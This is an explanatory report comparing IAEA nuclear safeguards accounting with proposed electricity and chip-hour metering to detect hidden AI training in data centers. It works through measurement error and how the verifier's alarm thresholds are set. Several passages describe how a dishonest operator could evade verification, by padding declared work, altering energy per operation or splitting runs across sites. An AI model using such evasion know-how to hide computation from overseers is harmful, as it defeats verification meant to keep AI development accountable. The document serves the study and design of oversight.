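# Metering points at data-center boundaries and the nuclear flow measurement points they copy

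## Flow measurement points in nuclear plants and the parts of an AI data center

Boundary metering is a proposed way to check what work an AI data center does. An outside inspector, the verifier, would put meters on the site's electricity supply, power distribution, network links and perhaps its chips, then compare the readings with what the site's operator has declared. A data center becomes a declared facility once the operator has reported its location, equipment and permitted work to the verifier. The proposal aims to detect hidden computation, which is work that runs in a declared facility but does not appear in the declaration. As of October 2026, no agreement in force requires meters of this kind to verify computation. Data centers already contain many meters, but operators and utilities installed them for billing and to keep the equipment running.

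The proposal copies how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, inspects nuclear plants. The IAEA made its first field inspection in 1962. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept the agency's checks, called safeguards, on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The inspectors look for diversion, which is the removal of uranium or plutonium from peaceful use to make a weapon. Their basic method is bookkeeping, in which the plant's operator keeps accounts of its nuclear material by weight and the inspectors measure some of the material themselves.

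### The material balance

Nuclear material accounting starts by setting the boundary of a material balance area. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as an area where it must be possible to determine how much nuclear material each transfer carries in or out and, when necessary, how much is inside. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a textbook from Brookhaven National Laboratory, compares the area to a bank account, with deposits, withdrawals and a balance that should be right at the end of the month.

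According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), most facilities form a single area covering the whole plant, while large and complicated ones may need several because one boundary around everything gives too little internal control. The standard safeguards agreement, which the IAEA's board approved in 1971, ties the size of an area to how accurately the parties can close its balance. It also lets a state ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can in principle account for what enters and leaves without studying the step itself.

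Scales and instruments go at key measurement points. The IAEA defines these as places where the material is in a measurable form, which makes it possible to determine how much is moving or how much is in stock. In US law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 75.4 Definitions* repeats this definition nearly word for word.

A flow key measurement point is where material enters, leaves or moves between accounting areas, such as the tank in which a plant measures dissolved fuel before chemical separation begins. An inventory key measurement point is where material is held, such as a storage vault. The IAEA handbook explains that the two kinds of point are used in different reports. When material crosses the boundary, the state files an inventory change report that names the flow point concerned. When the operator takes stock, the state files a physical inventory listing of the batches present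 at each inventory point. Movements within the boundary go unreported, with a few exceptions. For instance, a reactor consumes uranium and makes plutonium, so the accounts need an entry even though nothing has crossed the boundary.

At the end of each accounting period the operator compares the books with the stock:

MUF = beginning inventory + inputs − outputs − ending inventory

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. The first three terms together give the book inventory, the amount that should be present. Suppose a store begins the year with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. Its book inventory is then 110 kg. If the operator measures only 108 kg, the MUF is 2 kg. A positive MUF means an apparent loss, and a negative MUF means an apparent gain.

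When all the material is in countable items, such as intact fuel assemblies, an honest operator should find exactly zero material unaccounted for, and the IAEA treats any other result as a problem to investigate. Liquids and powders have to be measured. To find the plutonium in a tank, the operator converts a pressure reading into a liquid level and then a volume, draws samples, and multiplies the volume by the concentration the laboratory reports. Every step carries some error, and a badly mixed tank adds more. Material also remains in pipes, filters and process vessels, and operators estimate this residue, called hold-up, mostly from models.

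When the operator adds up a year of measurements, random error tends to cancel because it varies from one measurement to the next. Systematic error, such as that of a slightly miscalibrated scale, shifts every measurement the same way, so repeating the measurements does not remove it. If a plant measures 8,000 kg of plutonium a year in 100 batches of 80 kg, an independent random error of 1% comes to 0.8 kg per batch but only 8 kg over the year (0.8 times the square root of 100). A shared systematic error of 1% comes to 80 kg.

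The standard deviation of the MUF, written σMUF, measures how far the result of an honest plant typically strays from zero. If the errors in the four terms are independent of one another, their variances add:

σMUF² = σ²(beginning inventory) + σ²(inputs) + σ²(outputs) + σ²(ending inventory)

The IAEA publishes the relative uncertainty it expects at each type of plant, based on operating experience from the 1970s. The values range from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 1% for plutonium reprocessing, with uranium fuel fabrication at 0.3%. The figure is 4% for a separate scrap store and 25% for a waste store.

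### A reprocessing plant with eight tons of plutonium

Reprocessing plants dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium. The textbook example is Rokkasho in Japan, which was still unfinished when Rosenthal and colleagues wrote. It is designed to process 800 tons of fuel a year, containing about eight tons of plutonium. Applying the IAEA's 1% to 8,000 kg gives a σMUF of about 80 kg.

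The IAEA sets the significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg, roughly the amount at which one can no longer rule out the making of a nuclear explosive, including losses in manufacture. One standard deviation of ordinary measurement error at such a plant therefore equals ten significant quantities.

A statistical test is unlikely to detect the loss of one significant quantity, 8 kg, when σMUF is 80 kg. The verifier has to choose a threshold that honest plants seldom exceed, and the IAEA gives 1% as a typical false-alarm rate, the share of honest results that a test wrongly flags. If errors are normally distributed, a test for losses at that rate raises an alarm only when the measured shortfall exceeds about 186 kg. A plant that had lost exactly 8 kg would set off the alarm 1.3% of the time, compared with 1% for an honest plant. For a 90% chance of detection, the loss would have to reach about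 289 kg, or 36 significant quantities.

Better instruments have not solved the problem. Rosenthal and colleagues still describe accuracies better than 1% as difficult to achieve, both for the liquid entering the process and for the powder leaving it. A significant quantity is a fixed weight, but the measurement error grows with throughput, so a loss of that size is harder to detect at a larger plant. At a plant that handled 100 kg a year, the same 1% error would be 1 kg, and a missing 8 kg would be eight standard deviations from zero.

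### What inspectors add to the accounts

Even a precise balance would prove little if the operator supplied every number in it. The IAEA plans its inspections on the assumption that a state might divert material and try to hide the diversion. A diverter who keeps truthful books can hide the loss within the measurement error, which inspectors call diversion into MUF. A diverter who falsifies the books can make them balance, but some containers will then hold less than recorded, and an inspector who measures one of them can find the shortfall. Waste measurements are so poor that an operator can also hide missing product by overstating the plutonium in the waste by the same amount.

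Rosenthal and colleagues give the example of a store of forty cans, each holding about 2 kg of plutonium. In their example, the operator empties four cans and takes 0.1 kg from each of the other 36, for a total of 11.6 kg. An inspector who counts the cans still finds forty. A crude measurement is enough to detect an empty can, but detecting 0.1 kg missing from 2 kg takes a much more accurate one. So inspectors use quick methods on many items and their most accurate methods on a few.

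They also have to decide how many cans to measure. The IAEA uses the formula

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, β the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D the smallest number of emptied items that would yield the amount of concern. Four empty cans of 2 kg make one significant quantity, so D is 4. For a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, the formula gives 18 cans out of forty. For a 20% chance it gives 3. The agency uses both levels, depending on the material.

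The inspection scheme at Rokkasho adds several measures to sampling and an annual balance. During construction, inspectors examined the plant for hidden routes in a complex that has 1,700 km of pipes. They have a laboratory on site, and seals, cameras and unattended instruments supplement their own measurements. Sensors inside the process allow a new balance every five to fifteen days without a shutdown.

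Shorter periods help because less plutonium passes through in each one. Over ten days, an evenly running plant would handle about 220 kg. A 1% error on that is 2.2 kg, plus the error in measuring what is in the vessels at the start and end. A sudden removal of 8 kg has a fair chance of being noticed despite these errors. A slow removal may go unnoticed, because 8 kg spread over a year is about 0.2 kg in each ten-day period, and if the 1% error is systematic, it still adds up to 80 kg over the year.

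Diversions must also be detected quickly, because the IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium oxide into weapon components in one to three weeks. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA therefore set a goal of detecting an abrupt diversion of separated plutonium within one month, though the period could be longer in states where it had found no sign of undeclared activity.

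All of this applies only to material that is already in the accounts. After the 1991 Gulf War, a large secret weapon program came to light in Iraq. The IAEA had not detected it, even though Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Member states responded with the Model Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access to information and places so that they can look for undeclared activities.

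### How electricity reaches an accelerator

The utility feed, the high-voltage line that brings power from the grid, is the closest thing in a data center to a pipe running in from outside. At the site's substation, a transformer lowers the voltage and switchgear divides the supply among the buildings. More transformers then lower the voltage to the few hundred volts that most indoor equipment uses. Large sites may have more than one feed. Some also have their own gas turbines or solar panels, which supply power on the site's side of the utility's meter.

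Battery banks and diesel generators sit beside the main path as backup. The batteries carry the load through the first seconds or minutes of an outage, and the generators take over if it lasts longer. In material balance terms, a battery is an inventory and a generator is an input, so an energy account for the building has to include both.

Power then passes to the power distribution units (PDUs), each of which feeds a row or rack of servers. A rack is a tall cabinet that holds servers, and each server is a single computer with its own processors, memory, fans and network cards. Power supplies in the server or rack convert alternating current to direct current, and small converters beside each chip lower the voltage to around one volt.

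The accelerator, a chip built for AI computation, is at the end of the chain. The server version of NVIDIA's H100, a common accelerator, draws up to about 700 watts. A server usually holds eight, which together can draw 5.6 kW, while the complete server can draw about 10 kW. A reading at the server's plug therefore includes a good deal of electricity that does not reach the accelerators.

Cooling equipment draws its power from a separate branch. The IT load is the power drawn by servers and network equipment, excluding cooling and distribution losses. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the facility's total energy divided by its IT energy. A site that takes 100 MW from the grid at a PUE of 1.25 has an IT load of 80 MW. If the network equipment drew no power, that would run about 8,000 of the servers just described, containing 64,000 accelerators in total.

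### How data move through the building

Data travel over several layers of links, and the capacity per accelerator falls sharply outside the server. Inside a server, short direct connections join the accelerators, and an H100 can send about 450 gigabytes a second to its neighbors over them. The network that joins servers across a hall uses copper cable or optical fiber and stacks of switches, and an H100's share of it is typically about 50 gigabytes a second.

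Bundles of fiber connect halls, and sometimes campuses, so that several buildings can work on the same job. At the edge of the site, routers connect the internal network to the internet and to the operator's private lines. Users' requests arrive here and answers leave, as do copies of models and training data. Most operators also run a separate management network, with much less capacity, that staff use to start, stop and monitor the machines.

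### Operations, training and inference

An operation is one arithmetic step on a chip, such as an addition or a multiplication. A FLOP is an operation on floating-point numbers, which have a movable decimal point. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOPs a second in the 16-bit format common in AI work. Real programs reach only part of that rate because the chip spends time waiting for data.

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output. Training adjusts these numbers over a great many steps. At each step, the accelerators run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the text that actually follows, calculate how a small change in each parameter would reduce the error, and apply the changes. In a large run, thousands of accelerators share the work and have to combine their corrections at every step, which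 puts heavy traffic on the links inside a hall and, if the job spans several halls, between them. From time to time the system saves a full copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, so that the run can resume after a fault.

Inference uses the finished model to produce output without changing its parameters. The model takes in a prompt and generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A single copy of a model may need only a few accelerators, and separate copies have little need to exchange data, so an inference hall can serve millions of people with much less internal traffic than a training run of the same size.

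A common rule of thumb is that inference takes two operations per parameter for each token and training takes six, because calculating the corrections takes about twice as many operations as the prediction. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 4.2 × 10^24 operations. Some laws set their thresholds for regulating models in operations. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak rate would finish this training run in about 12 days. A 1,000-token answer from the same model takes about 1.4 × 10^14 operations, so the training run uses as many operations as about 30 billion such answers.

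Training and inference are harder to separate in practice. In reinforcement learning, a form of training that developers now use heavily, the model generates large amounts of output, a grader scores it, and then the parameters change. During generation, the accelerators do much the same work as they would for paying customers. An operator could therefore generate the output in a hall declared for inference only, send it over a network link, and update the parameters somewhere else.

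## Which quantities in a data center can be balanced

The equation for material unaccounted for works because plutonium does not appear or vanish inside a store, apart from slow radioactive decay, which the accounts can allow for. Whatever came in and did not go out must still be there, and an inspector can measure it. An equivalent account for a data center would need a quantity that is not created or destroyed inside the boundary and that remains as a measurable stock until it leaves. Chips and energy meet these conditions, but data and operations do not, and most proposed limits on AI training are set in operations.

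### An example facility

A hypothetical declared facility has 16,384 H100-class accelerators in 2,048 servers of eight, and a steady IT load of 22 MW. At 10 kW each, the servers draw about 20.5 MW of that, and network and storage equipment draws the rest. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, uses a rule of thumb of 10 MW per 10,000 such chips, which would give about 16 MW here. With a PUE of 1.2 and the 22 MW IT load, the whole site draws 26.4 MW from the grid.

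The operator declares that the chips worked all month at 40% utilization, meaning 40% of their peak rate of 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Over a month of 30 days, or 720 hours, the figures are:

Chip-hours: 16,384 × 720 = 11.8 million

Capacity: 11.8 million × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 = 4.2 × 10^25 operations

Declared work: 40% of capacity = 1.7 × 10^25 operations

IT energy: 22 MW × 720 hours = 15.8 GWh

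### Testing chips, energy, data and operations

Accelerators can be balanced like intact fuel assemblies. An inspector can count them, read their serial numbers and expect the books to match exactly. If the example facility receives 40 replacement chips in a month and ships out 40 failed ones, it must still hold 16,384. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors count the chips in each data center and install cameras to make sure none leaves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of similar proposals, compares a registry that follows each chip from factory to scrapyard with nuclear material accountancy. It adds that fewer than two dozen plants could make advanced chips as of 2023, which makes such a registry easier to enforce.

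An exact chip count does not show what the chips were used for. In this respect an accelerator is more like a reactor than like plutonium, because it is the equipment that makes the product of concern and stays in its rack after making it.

Energy can also be balanced, because the electricity that enters the building leaves as heat or stays in a battery. In the example month, 19.0 GWh comes in from the grid, of which 15.8 GWh goes to the IT equipment and 3.2 GWh to cooling and distribution losses. Reconciling several meters is a useful check on the instruments, since a disagreement larger than their known errors may mean that one is faulty or that someone has connected an unmetered cable. But chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat whatever they compute, so the balance holds equally well for hidden and declared work. A large, steady load is not unique to AI either. *How to Catch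 a GPU* cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which draw up to 500 MW.

Data cannot be balanced because copying creates them and deletion destroys them. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 140 gigabytes, and the operator can send a copy to another site and still have the original. Training such a model might take in ten trillion tokens of text, perhaps 40,000 gigabytes, and produce only those 140 gigabytes. A meter on a network link can count bytes accurately, but that count can't be used to calculate what remains inside the data center.

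Operations leave no stock to count. When a chip performs a multiplication, the energy turns into heat, so both inventory terms in the balance equation are always zero. The results may survive, for example as a checkpoint, but a checkpoint's size depends on the number of parameters, not on how long the training lasted. A 70-billion-parameter model occupies 140 gigabytes whether it was trained on one trillion tokens or ten. The operator can also delete the checkpoint.

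Computation leaves no stock to inspect, which matters most when the operator lies. If a plant removes plutonium in March and falsifies its records, inspectors can still find the shortage in June, but a false statement about March's computation leaves no such shortage to find. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes, in effect, creating a stock by having software in each chip occasionally save a copy of the model parameters in the chip's memory. Inspectors would later check a sample of these copies against the operator's training records. This might give inspectors something to check, but it requires verification inside the chips rather than at the data-center boundary.

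### Balancing chip-hours

With no stock of operations to measure, the nearest substitute is a balance of time:

chip-hours available = declared use + declared idle time

A chip-hour is one accelerator running for one hour. Measuring the left side of the balance requires only a chip count and a clock. The operator cannot save unused hours for next month or create more without installing more chips. Scher and Thiergart describe how a verifier could use this balance. The data center would keep a registry of what its chips did, the verifier would confirm the entries, and the operator would then show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run.

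An operator can always write down numbers that make the equation true, so the equation's usefulness depends on checking the terms on its right-hand side. Idle time is the easier term to check, because a working server normally draws more power than an idle one. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest putting electricity meters on the power distribution units (PDUs) to count active chip-hours.

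Checking declared use is harder, because the verifier has to decide how many hours the declared work should have taken. Baker and colleagues give this formula:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilization)

Actual utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the hardware, the program and the kind of work. The verifier has to assume that the operator is efficient, because hidden work could run during any time allowed for inefficiency.

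If the verifier assumes 50% utilization at the example facility, where the true figure is 40%, the declared 1.7 × 10^25 operations account for only 9.4 million chip-hours. That leaves 2.4 million chip-hours, or 20% of the total, which at 50% utilization would be enough for another 4.2 × 10^24 operations. The operator is honest but slower than assumed, and the balance is the same as if it had finished early and run something else. If the verifier assumes 40% instead, the honest operator passes, but so does a dishonest one that reaches 50% and uses the spare time for undeclared work. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best rate achievable in practice and giving operators technical help to reach it, possibly with compensation.

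The operator could also overstate its declared work so that it appears to account for the hours. It could list the same job twice, or submit a program padded with calculations that the chips never ran. Similarly, a nuclear operator could overstate the plutonium in its waste. The verifier can look for duplicate entries and rerun samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, although Baker and colleagues consider padded programs harder to catch than duplicates.

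### Comparing metered energy with a prediction

Energy offers another substitute balance:

unexplained energy = metered energy − predicted energy of the declared work

The predicted energy use is the declared number of operations times the energy per operation, plus an allowance for everything else that draws power. In the example month, 15.8 GWh (5.7 × 10^13 joules) divided by 1.7 × 10^25 operations is about 3.4 trillionths of a joule per operation, including the energy used by fans, memory and network equipment.

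Suppose the meter reads 15.8 GWh and the verifier's model predicts 15.0 GWh. The unexplained 0.8 GWh, about 5% of the reading, might have powered hidden computation, or the model's prediction might be 5% too low. A more accurate meter would not resolve this, because the uncertainty is in the prediction.

Material unaccounted for is the difference between the book inventory, which comes mainly from earlier measurements of the same material in the same unit, and a new measurement. Better scales and laboratory work make both more accurate. The energy balance, by contrast, compares a measurement with a statement about operations, converted into joules by a factor that nobody measured while the work was running.

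The operator also has some control over that factor. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that it depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage. The operator can change any of these, and a power meter can't show which one changed. The same energy total is therefore consistent with many different amounts of computation, and finding how much hidden work this permits requires a separate calculation. Kimpson and colleagues also have to assume that the declared work ran, since a power meter can't confirm it. An operator who never ran the declared job could have spent the job's entire energy allowance on other work.

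Even an honest declaration may not match what the chips did. During training, programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. If the chips repeat the whole prediction step, they perform eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six. The meter registers the energy for all eight, but an operator who counts only the operations the training method requires will declare six. A verifier who made no allowance for repetition would find a third more computation than the operator declared. Baker and colleagues would cap the repetition, but they note that banning it would make training considerably less efficient.

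Nuclear inspectors also use models. In calorimetry, they measure the heat a plutonium sample gives off and convert it to a mass. According to the IAEA, the conversion uses standard heat rates for each isotope and a separate measurement of the isotopes present. Those heat rates are physical constants that operators cannot change, whereas the energy per computing operation has no fixed value. Inspectors also compare the radiation from spent fuel with a calculation based on the fuel's history. If the result looks wrong, they can measure the fuel again because it is still there.

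### How far the nuclear comparison holds

| Nuclear accounting | Nearest equivalent in a data center | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Countable item, such as a fuel assembly | Accelerator | The chip is equipment, and counting it does not show what it produced |
| Flow key measurement point | Meter on an electricity feed or network link | It measures energy or bytes, not operations |
| Beginning and ending inventory | None for operations | Nothing remains to measure |
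| Book inventory | Declared work, converted to chip-hours or joules | The conversion depends on a model |
| Material unaccounted for | Unexplained chip-hours or energy | The residual includes the model's error |
| Undeclared production in a declared reactor | Hidden computation | The product can be copied and has no appreciable weight |

The second-to-last difference does not necessarily invalidate the analogy, because inspectors still use the material balance at Rokkasho, where the measurement error far exceeds a significant quantity. Besides looking for missing material, the IAEA aims to detect undeclared production at declared facilities. Its example is a reactor operator who inserts undeclared uranium targets, irradiates them and removes them. Hidden computation is a very similar violation, since it also uses permitted equipment to produce something that the records omit.

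A data center is in some ways easy to monitor for this offense. Megawatts of power arrive over a few feeds, and Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters could measure an entire site's consumption. Meters run continuously, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that physical inspections cannot. Boundary readings also reveal less about an operator's models than inspecting its programs would, much as a special accounting area at a nuclear plant keeps inspectors out of a secret process step.

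Advocates of the analogy also stress how specialized the chips are. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium because chips are physical objects whose owners can be made to account for them, while algorithms and data are intangible. This is a good argument for counting chips, but it does not help a verifier count operations inside a facility whose chips are all present.

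The strongest objection is that a trained model is easier to move and use than the plutonium from the same reactor. Irradiated targets are heavy and radioactive, and the operator has to move them past cameras and detectors to a plant that can extract the plutonium. A trained model fits on a portable drive, or can be used immediately where it is. Shavit acknowledges that once someone has trained a model in violation of the rules, others can copy it undetectably. A nuclear inspector who notices a loss within weeks may still be in time to keep the missing material out of a weapon, but a verifier who notices unexplained energy use after a training run has ended may have learned only that a model probably exists.

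Boundary metering is therefore more like monitoring a reactor than weighing plutonium. It can set an upper bound on what the equipment could have produced if the verifier has independent evidence about the work the operator declared.

### What would count as a significant quantity

Inspectors need to know how large a loss matters before they can say how accurate their measurements should be. For plutonium, the IAEA uses 8 kg, which is partly a convention. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that 8 kg is not the minimum needed for a bomb, and reports that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg under different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded, which makes the choice of figure a political matter among its member states.

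For AI, the obvious candidates are thresholds on the number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act applies extra obligations to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but that requirement is no longer in force.

The lowest thresholds are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work toward AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The paper estimates that training the existing model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24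 operations, so the ban would cover a repeat of that run. The treaty would also forbid keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At 40% utilization, 16 such chips would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24.

The example facility is much faster. At its declared rate, it performs 10^22 operations in 25 minutes, 10^24 in 42 hours, 10^25 in 18 days and 10^26 in just under six months. A hidden training run of 10^24 operations would equal 5.9% of a month's declared work, and one of 10^25 would equal 59%.

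These percentages determine how precisely a verifier would have to estimate the total operations. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a 90% chance of detection, the amount of concern must be about 3.6 standard deviations, as in the plutonium example. To detect 10^24 hidden operations in a month, the estimate would need a standard deviation of no more than 1.6% of the declared work. For 10^25, the limit would be 16%. If the operator spread the hidden work over a year, a tactic the IAEA calls protracted diversion in the nuclear case, the limits would tighten to about 0.14% and 1.4%. The calculation also understates the difficulty, because it treats errors as random, while a dishonest operator would push the energy per operation in whichever direction helped it.

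A fixed number of operations is a less stable measure of danger than a fixed weight of plutonium. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at the same scale more capable over time, and they allow for the thresholds to be revised. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists four ways around a training threshold that other researchers have identified: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger one, enlarging a model after training it below the limit, and using more computation when the model answers questions. Training thresholds generally exclude the computation used to answer questions, so a verifier who finds 10^24 unexplained operations would still have to show that they were used for training.

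The operator could also split a training run among several facilities. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips might carry out a large run together. If ten facilities like the example split a hidden run of 10^24 operations equally over one month, the run would add only 0.6% to each facility's declared work. The verifier would have to add up the unexplained amounts from all ten, and any error common to its predictions would add up too.

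## Electricity meters from the utility feed to the server

A verifier could measure the example facility's electricity in at least six places, from the meter on the utility's line to the wiring that supplies a single accelerator. Baker and colleagues describe a trade-off between them. The total at the feed includes electricity used by ordinary processors, network chips and cooling equipment, which the verifier has to estimate and subtract, and every estimate adds error. Meters closer to the accelerators leave less to subtract, but a site needs many more of them, and the closest ones may require changes to the servers.

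The amount to subtract is large because the facility's 16,384 accelerators, at 700 watts each, can draw at most 11.5 MW, which is 43% of the 26.4 MW at the feed.

The table compares the six places. It assumes transformers that each serve about 2.5 MW and racks that hold four servers. The accuracy figures are typical values for the instrument alone.

| Metering point | Load it covers | Owner today | Accuracy | Usual reporting interval | Number at the example facility |
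|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility revenue meter | Whole site, less any on-site generation | Utility | 0.2% | 15 minutes | One per feed |
| Substation or transformer meter | One building or block of halls | Operator, sometimes the utility | 0.1–0.5% | Seconds to minutes | About 12 |
| Backup-supply output | Everything the batteries protect | Operator | 1–2% | Seconds to minutes | About 12 |
| PDU or busway | A row or rack | Operator | 0.5–1% | Seconds to minutes | About 1,000 |
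| Rack power shelf | The servers in one rack | Operator | No metering class | About a second | 512 or more |
| Accelerator supply | One accelerator | Usually nobody | Depends on the probe | Up to millions of readings a second | 16,384 |

### The utility's meter

The voltage on a utility feed is too high to connect to a meter directly. A current transformer around each conductor produces a small current proportional to the current in the conductor, and a voltage transformer does the same for the voltage. The meter multiplies the two and adds up the energy over time. Its reading therefore depends on three kinds of device, each with its own error.

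ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, publishes detailed rules for the meters it reads itself, mainly at power plants and at the borders between utilities. Large customers' meters are similar. ERCOT's *Settlement Metering Operating Guide* (2021) requires meters in the 0.2 accuracy class, which ANSI, the American standards institute, defines as within 0.2% of the true value at full load. ERCOT's *Settlement Metering Operating Guide* (2026) sets a slightly stricter limit for calibration, allowing an error of 0.15% when technicians test the meter at full test current and at a tenth of it.

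The instrument transformers usually contribute more error than the meter. A common American accuracy class allows 0.3% for each of them. If all three devices are at their limits and their errors are independent, the combined error is about 0.47%, or 124 kW at the example facility. If they all err in the same direction, it is 0.8%, or 211 kW. These errors equal the power draw of 12 to 21 of the site's 2,048 servers. Most of the error is a fixed offset, so averaging a month of readings does not remove it. In Britain, Elexon's *Code of Practice 2*, which covers circuits of up to about 100 MW, has separate provisions for overall accuracy and for correcting the error of the measurement transformers.

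The meter's position also affects its reading. A large power transformer loses perhaps half a percent of the power passing through it as heat, and a meter on the low-voltage side misses that loss unless someone programs in a correction. ERCOT requires its meters to support such corrections. A verifier would need to know the correction setting, because half a percent of 26.4 MW is 132 kW, about the same as the measurement error.

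A revenue meter of this type stores one reading every 15 minutes and keeps at least 45 days of them. At the example facility, each reading would be about 6.6 MWh, and a 30-day month would yield 2,880 readings. Utilities need little more than this for billing. Oncor, a Texas utility, adjusts bills using the 15-minute interval with the month's highest demand, according to its customer page *Commercial Metering*. Readings this far apart are enough for an energy total but far too infrequent for recognizing training. That requires a meter that takes at least two readings a second, according to simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

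The revenue meter's main advantage is that the operator does not control it. In Texas the utility is responsible for the meter's accuracy, and the meter must log power failures, clock changes and any reprogramming. CenterPoint Energy, the utility that serves Houston, forbids passing real-time revenue-meter data to the customer through its substation link in its *Specification for Remote Telemetry of Interconnections*.

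That independence only helps if the verifier can trust the utility. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that monitoring at this level needs the utility's cooperation, which limits its use against an unwilling state. If the inspected state owns the utility, the utility's meter is hardly better evidence than the operator's own. The verifier would then have to install a separate meter, for example by clamping one around an input cable, as Kimpson and colleagues suggest. A second meter at the feed is cheap compared with the site, but installing it on a high-voltage connection may require a shutdown.

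### From the substation to the rack

Operators often meter the lines that leave their substation, and their meters can be more accurate than the utility's. Schneider Electric's ION9000, a power-quality meter for large electrical installations, is in the 0.1% accuracy class. These meters can measure each building's electricity use separately, but if a transformer supplies both servers and chillers, its meter measures only their combined use.

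The next point is the output of the uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, the equipment that switches the load to batteries when the grid fails. A meter here excludes the UPS's own losses, most of the cooling plant, and any servers wired around the UPS. Besides the remaining servers, it includes whatever else the operator has put on battery power, often pumps and fans that have to keep running during an outage. Some newer designs put the batteries in the racks, so there is no central output to measure. Batteries in either place can smooth rapid changes in the load, which makes it harder to recognize from upstream what kind of work the servers are doing.

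From there a hall may use floor-standing PDUs with cables to each rack, or a busway, which is an enclosed metal bar along the row with a connection box above each rack. Both can carry meters. Many racks also contain strip-shaped PDUs that the servers plug into, and Raritan sells one series with a stated accuracy of about 1%. Racks usually have two separate supplies so that they keep running if one fails. Load can move between the supplies at any moment, so a verifier has to meter both. The example's 512 server racks therefore need 1,024 rack PDUs, plus those for storage and network equipment.

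With that many instruments, independent errors of 1% nearly cancel in the total. A 1% error shared by the whole product line would put the total off by 205 kW, given that the servers draw 20.5 MW. The verifier could limit this problem by buying from more than one manufacturer and testing a sample against a more accurate meter.

Rack density considerably affects the number of meters. *From Chips to Grids*, a study by the European think tank interface, reports that AI data centers now routinely use racks of 30 to 120 kW, compared with 5 to 15 kW in traditional ones. At 120 kW per rack, the example's servers would fit into about 170 racks.

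These dense racks often replace the power supplies inside each server with a power shelf, which converts alternating current to direct current for the whole rack and feeds it to a shared bar. The shelf measures its input and output power and reports both over the management network, but the operator runs that network and the sensors were not designed for billing. H100 servers typically have their own power supplies with similar sensors.

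Meters at these points can't measure the accelerators separately from the rest of the server. A server drawing 7 kW might have eight accelerators working at moderate load, or five working hard and three idle. Baker and colleagues propose counting active chip-hours from a PDU meter, which therefore requires an assumption about partly used servers. The cautious assumption is that all eight accelerators are active.

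### Measuring a single accelerator

Some accelerators are plug-in cards with a power cable, and a sensor can go around the cable. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used such measurements from one card, an NVIDIA H200 NVL, taken with current-sensing hardware that the company Amodo Design provided. A card can also draw up to 75 watts through its slot, which a sensor on the cable would miss.

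The H100 modules in eight-accelerator servers have no individual power cables and draw power through the shared circuit board they plug into. To measure each module's power precisely, Baker and colleagues expect that a verifier may have to alter the server's design and insert a device called an interposer between each chip and its power supply. The example facility would need 16,384 interposers, and each would add a connection that could fail in expensive equipment.

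High-speed probes also produce a lot of data. Kimpson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that took ten million readings a second from one card. At two bytes per reading, sampling every accelerator in the example at that rate would produce 328 gigabytes a second. The verifier would have to process the signal on the spot or sample a few servers at a time.

### PUE and the weather

A verifier who has only the feed meter can estimate the IT load by dividing the reading by the site's PUE, but any error in the PUE causes an error in the estimate. If the true PUE at the example facility is 1.21 instead of 1.20, the IT load is 21.8 MW instead of 22 MW. This difference of about 180 kW is nearly as large as the worst-case error of the meter and its transformers combined.

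The verifier would need measurements from the particular site because published averages are too broad to help. *Information Is Power*, a 2026 brief by Maksimov from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the IT share of a data center's electricity as 60 to 95%. For a feed of 26.4 MW, that range puts the IT load between 15.8 and 25.1 MW. Servers alone account for 78% of the AI cluster's power in the example, while interface estimates 55 to 65% at peak.

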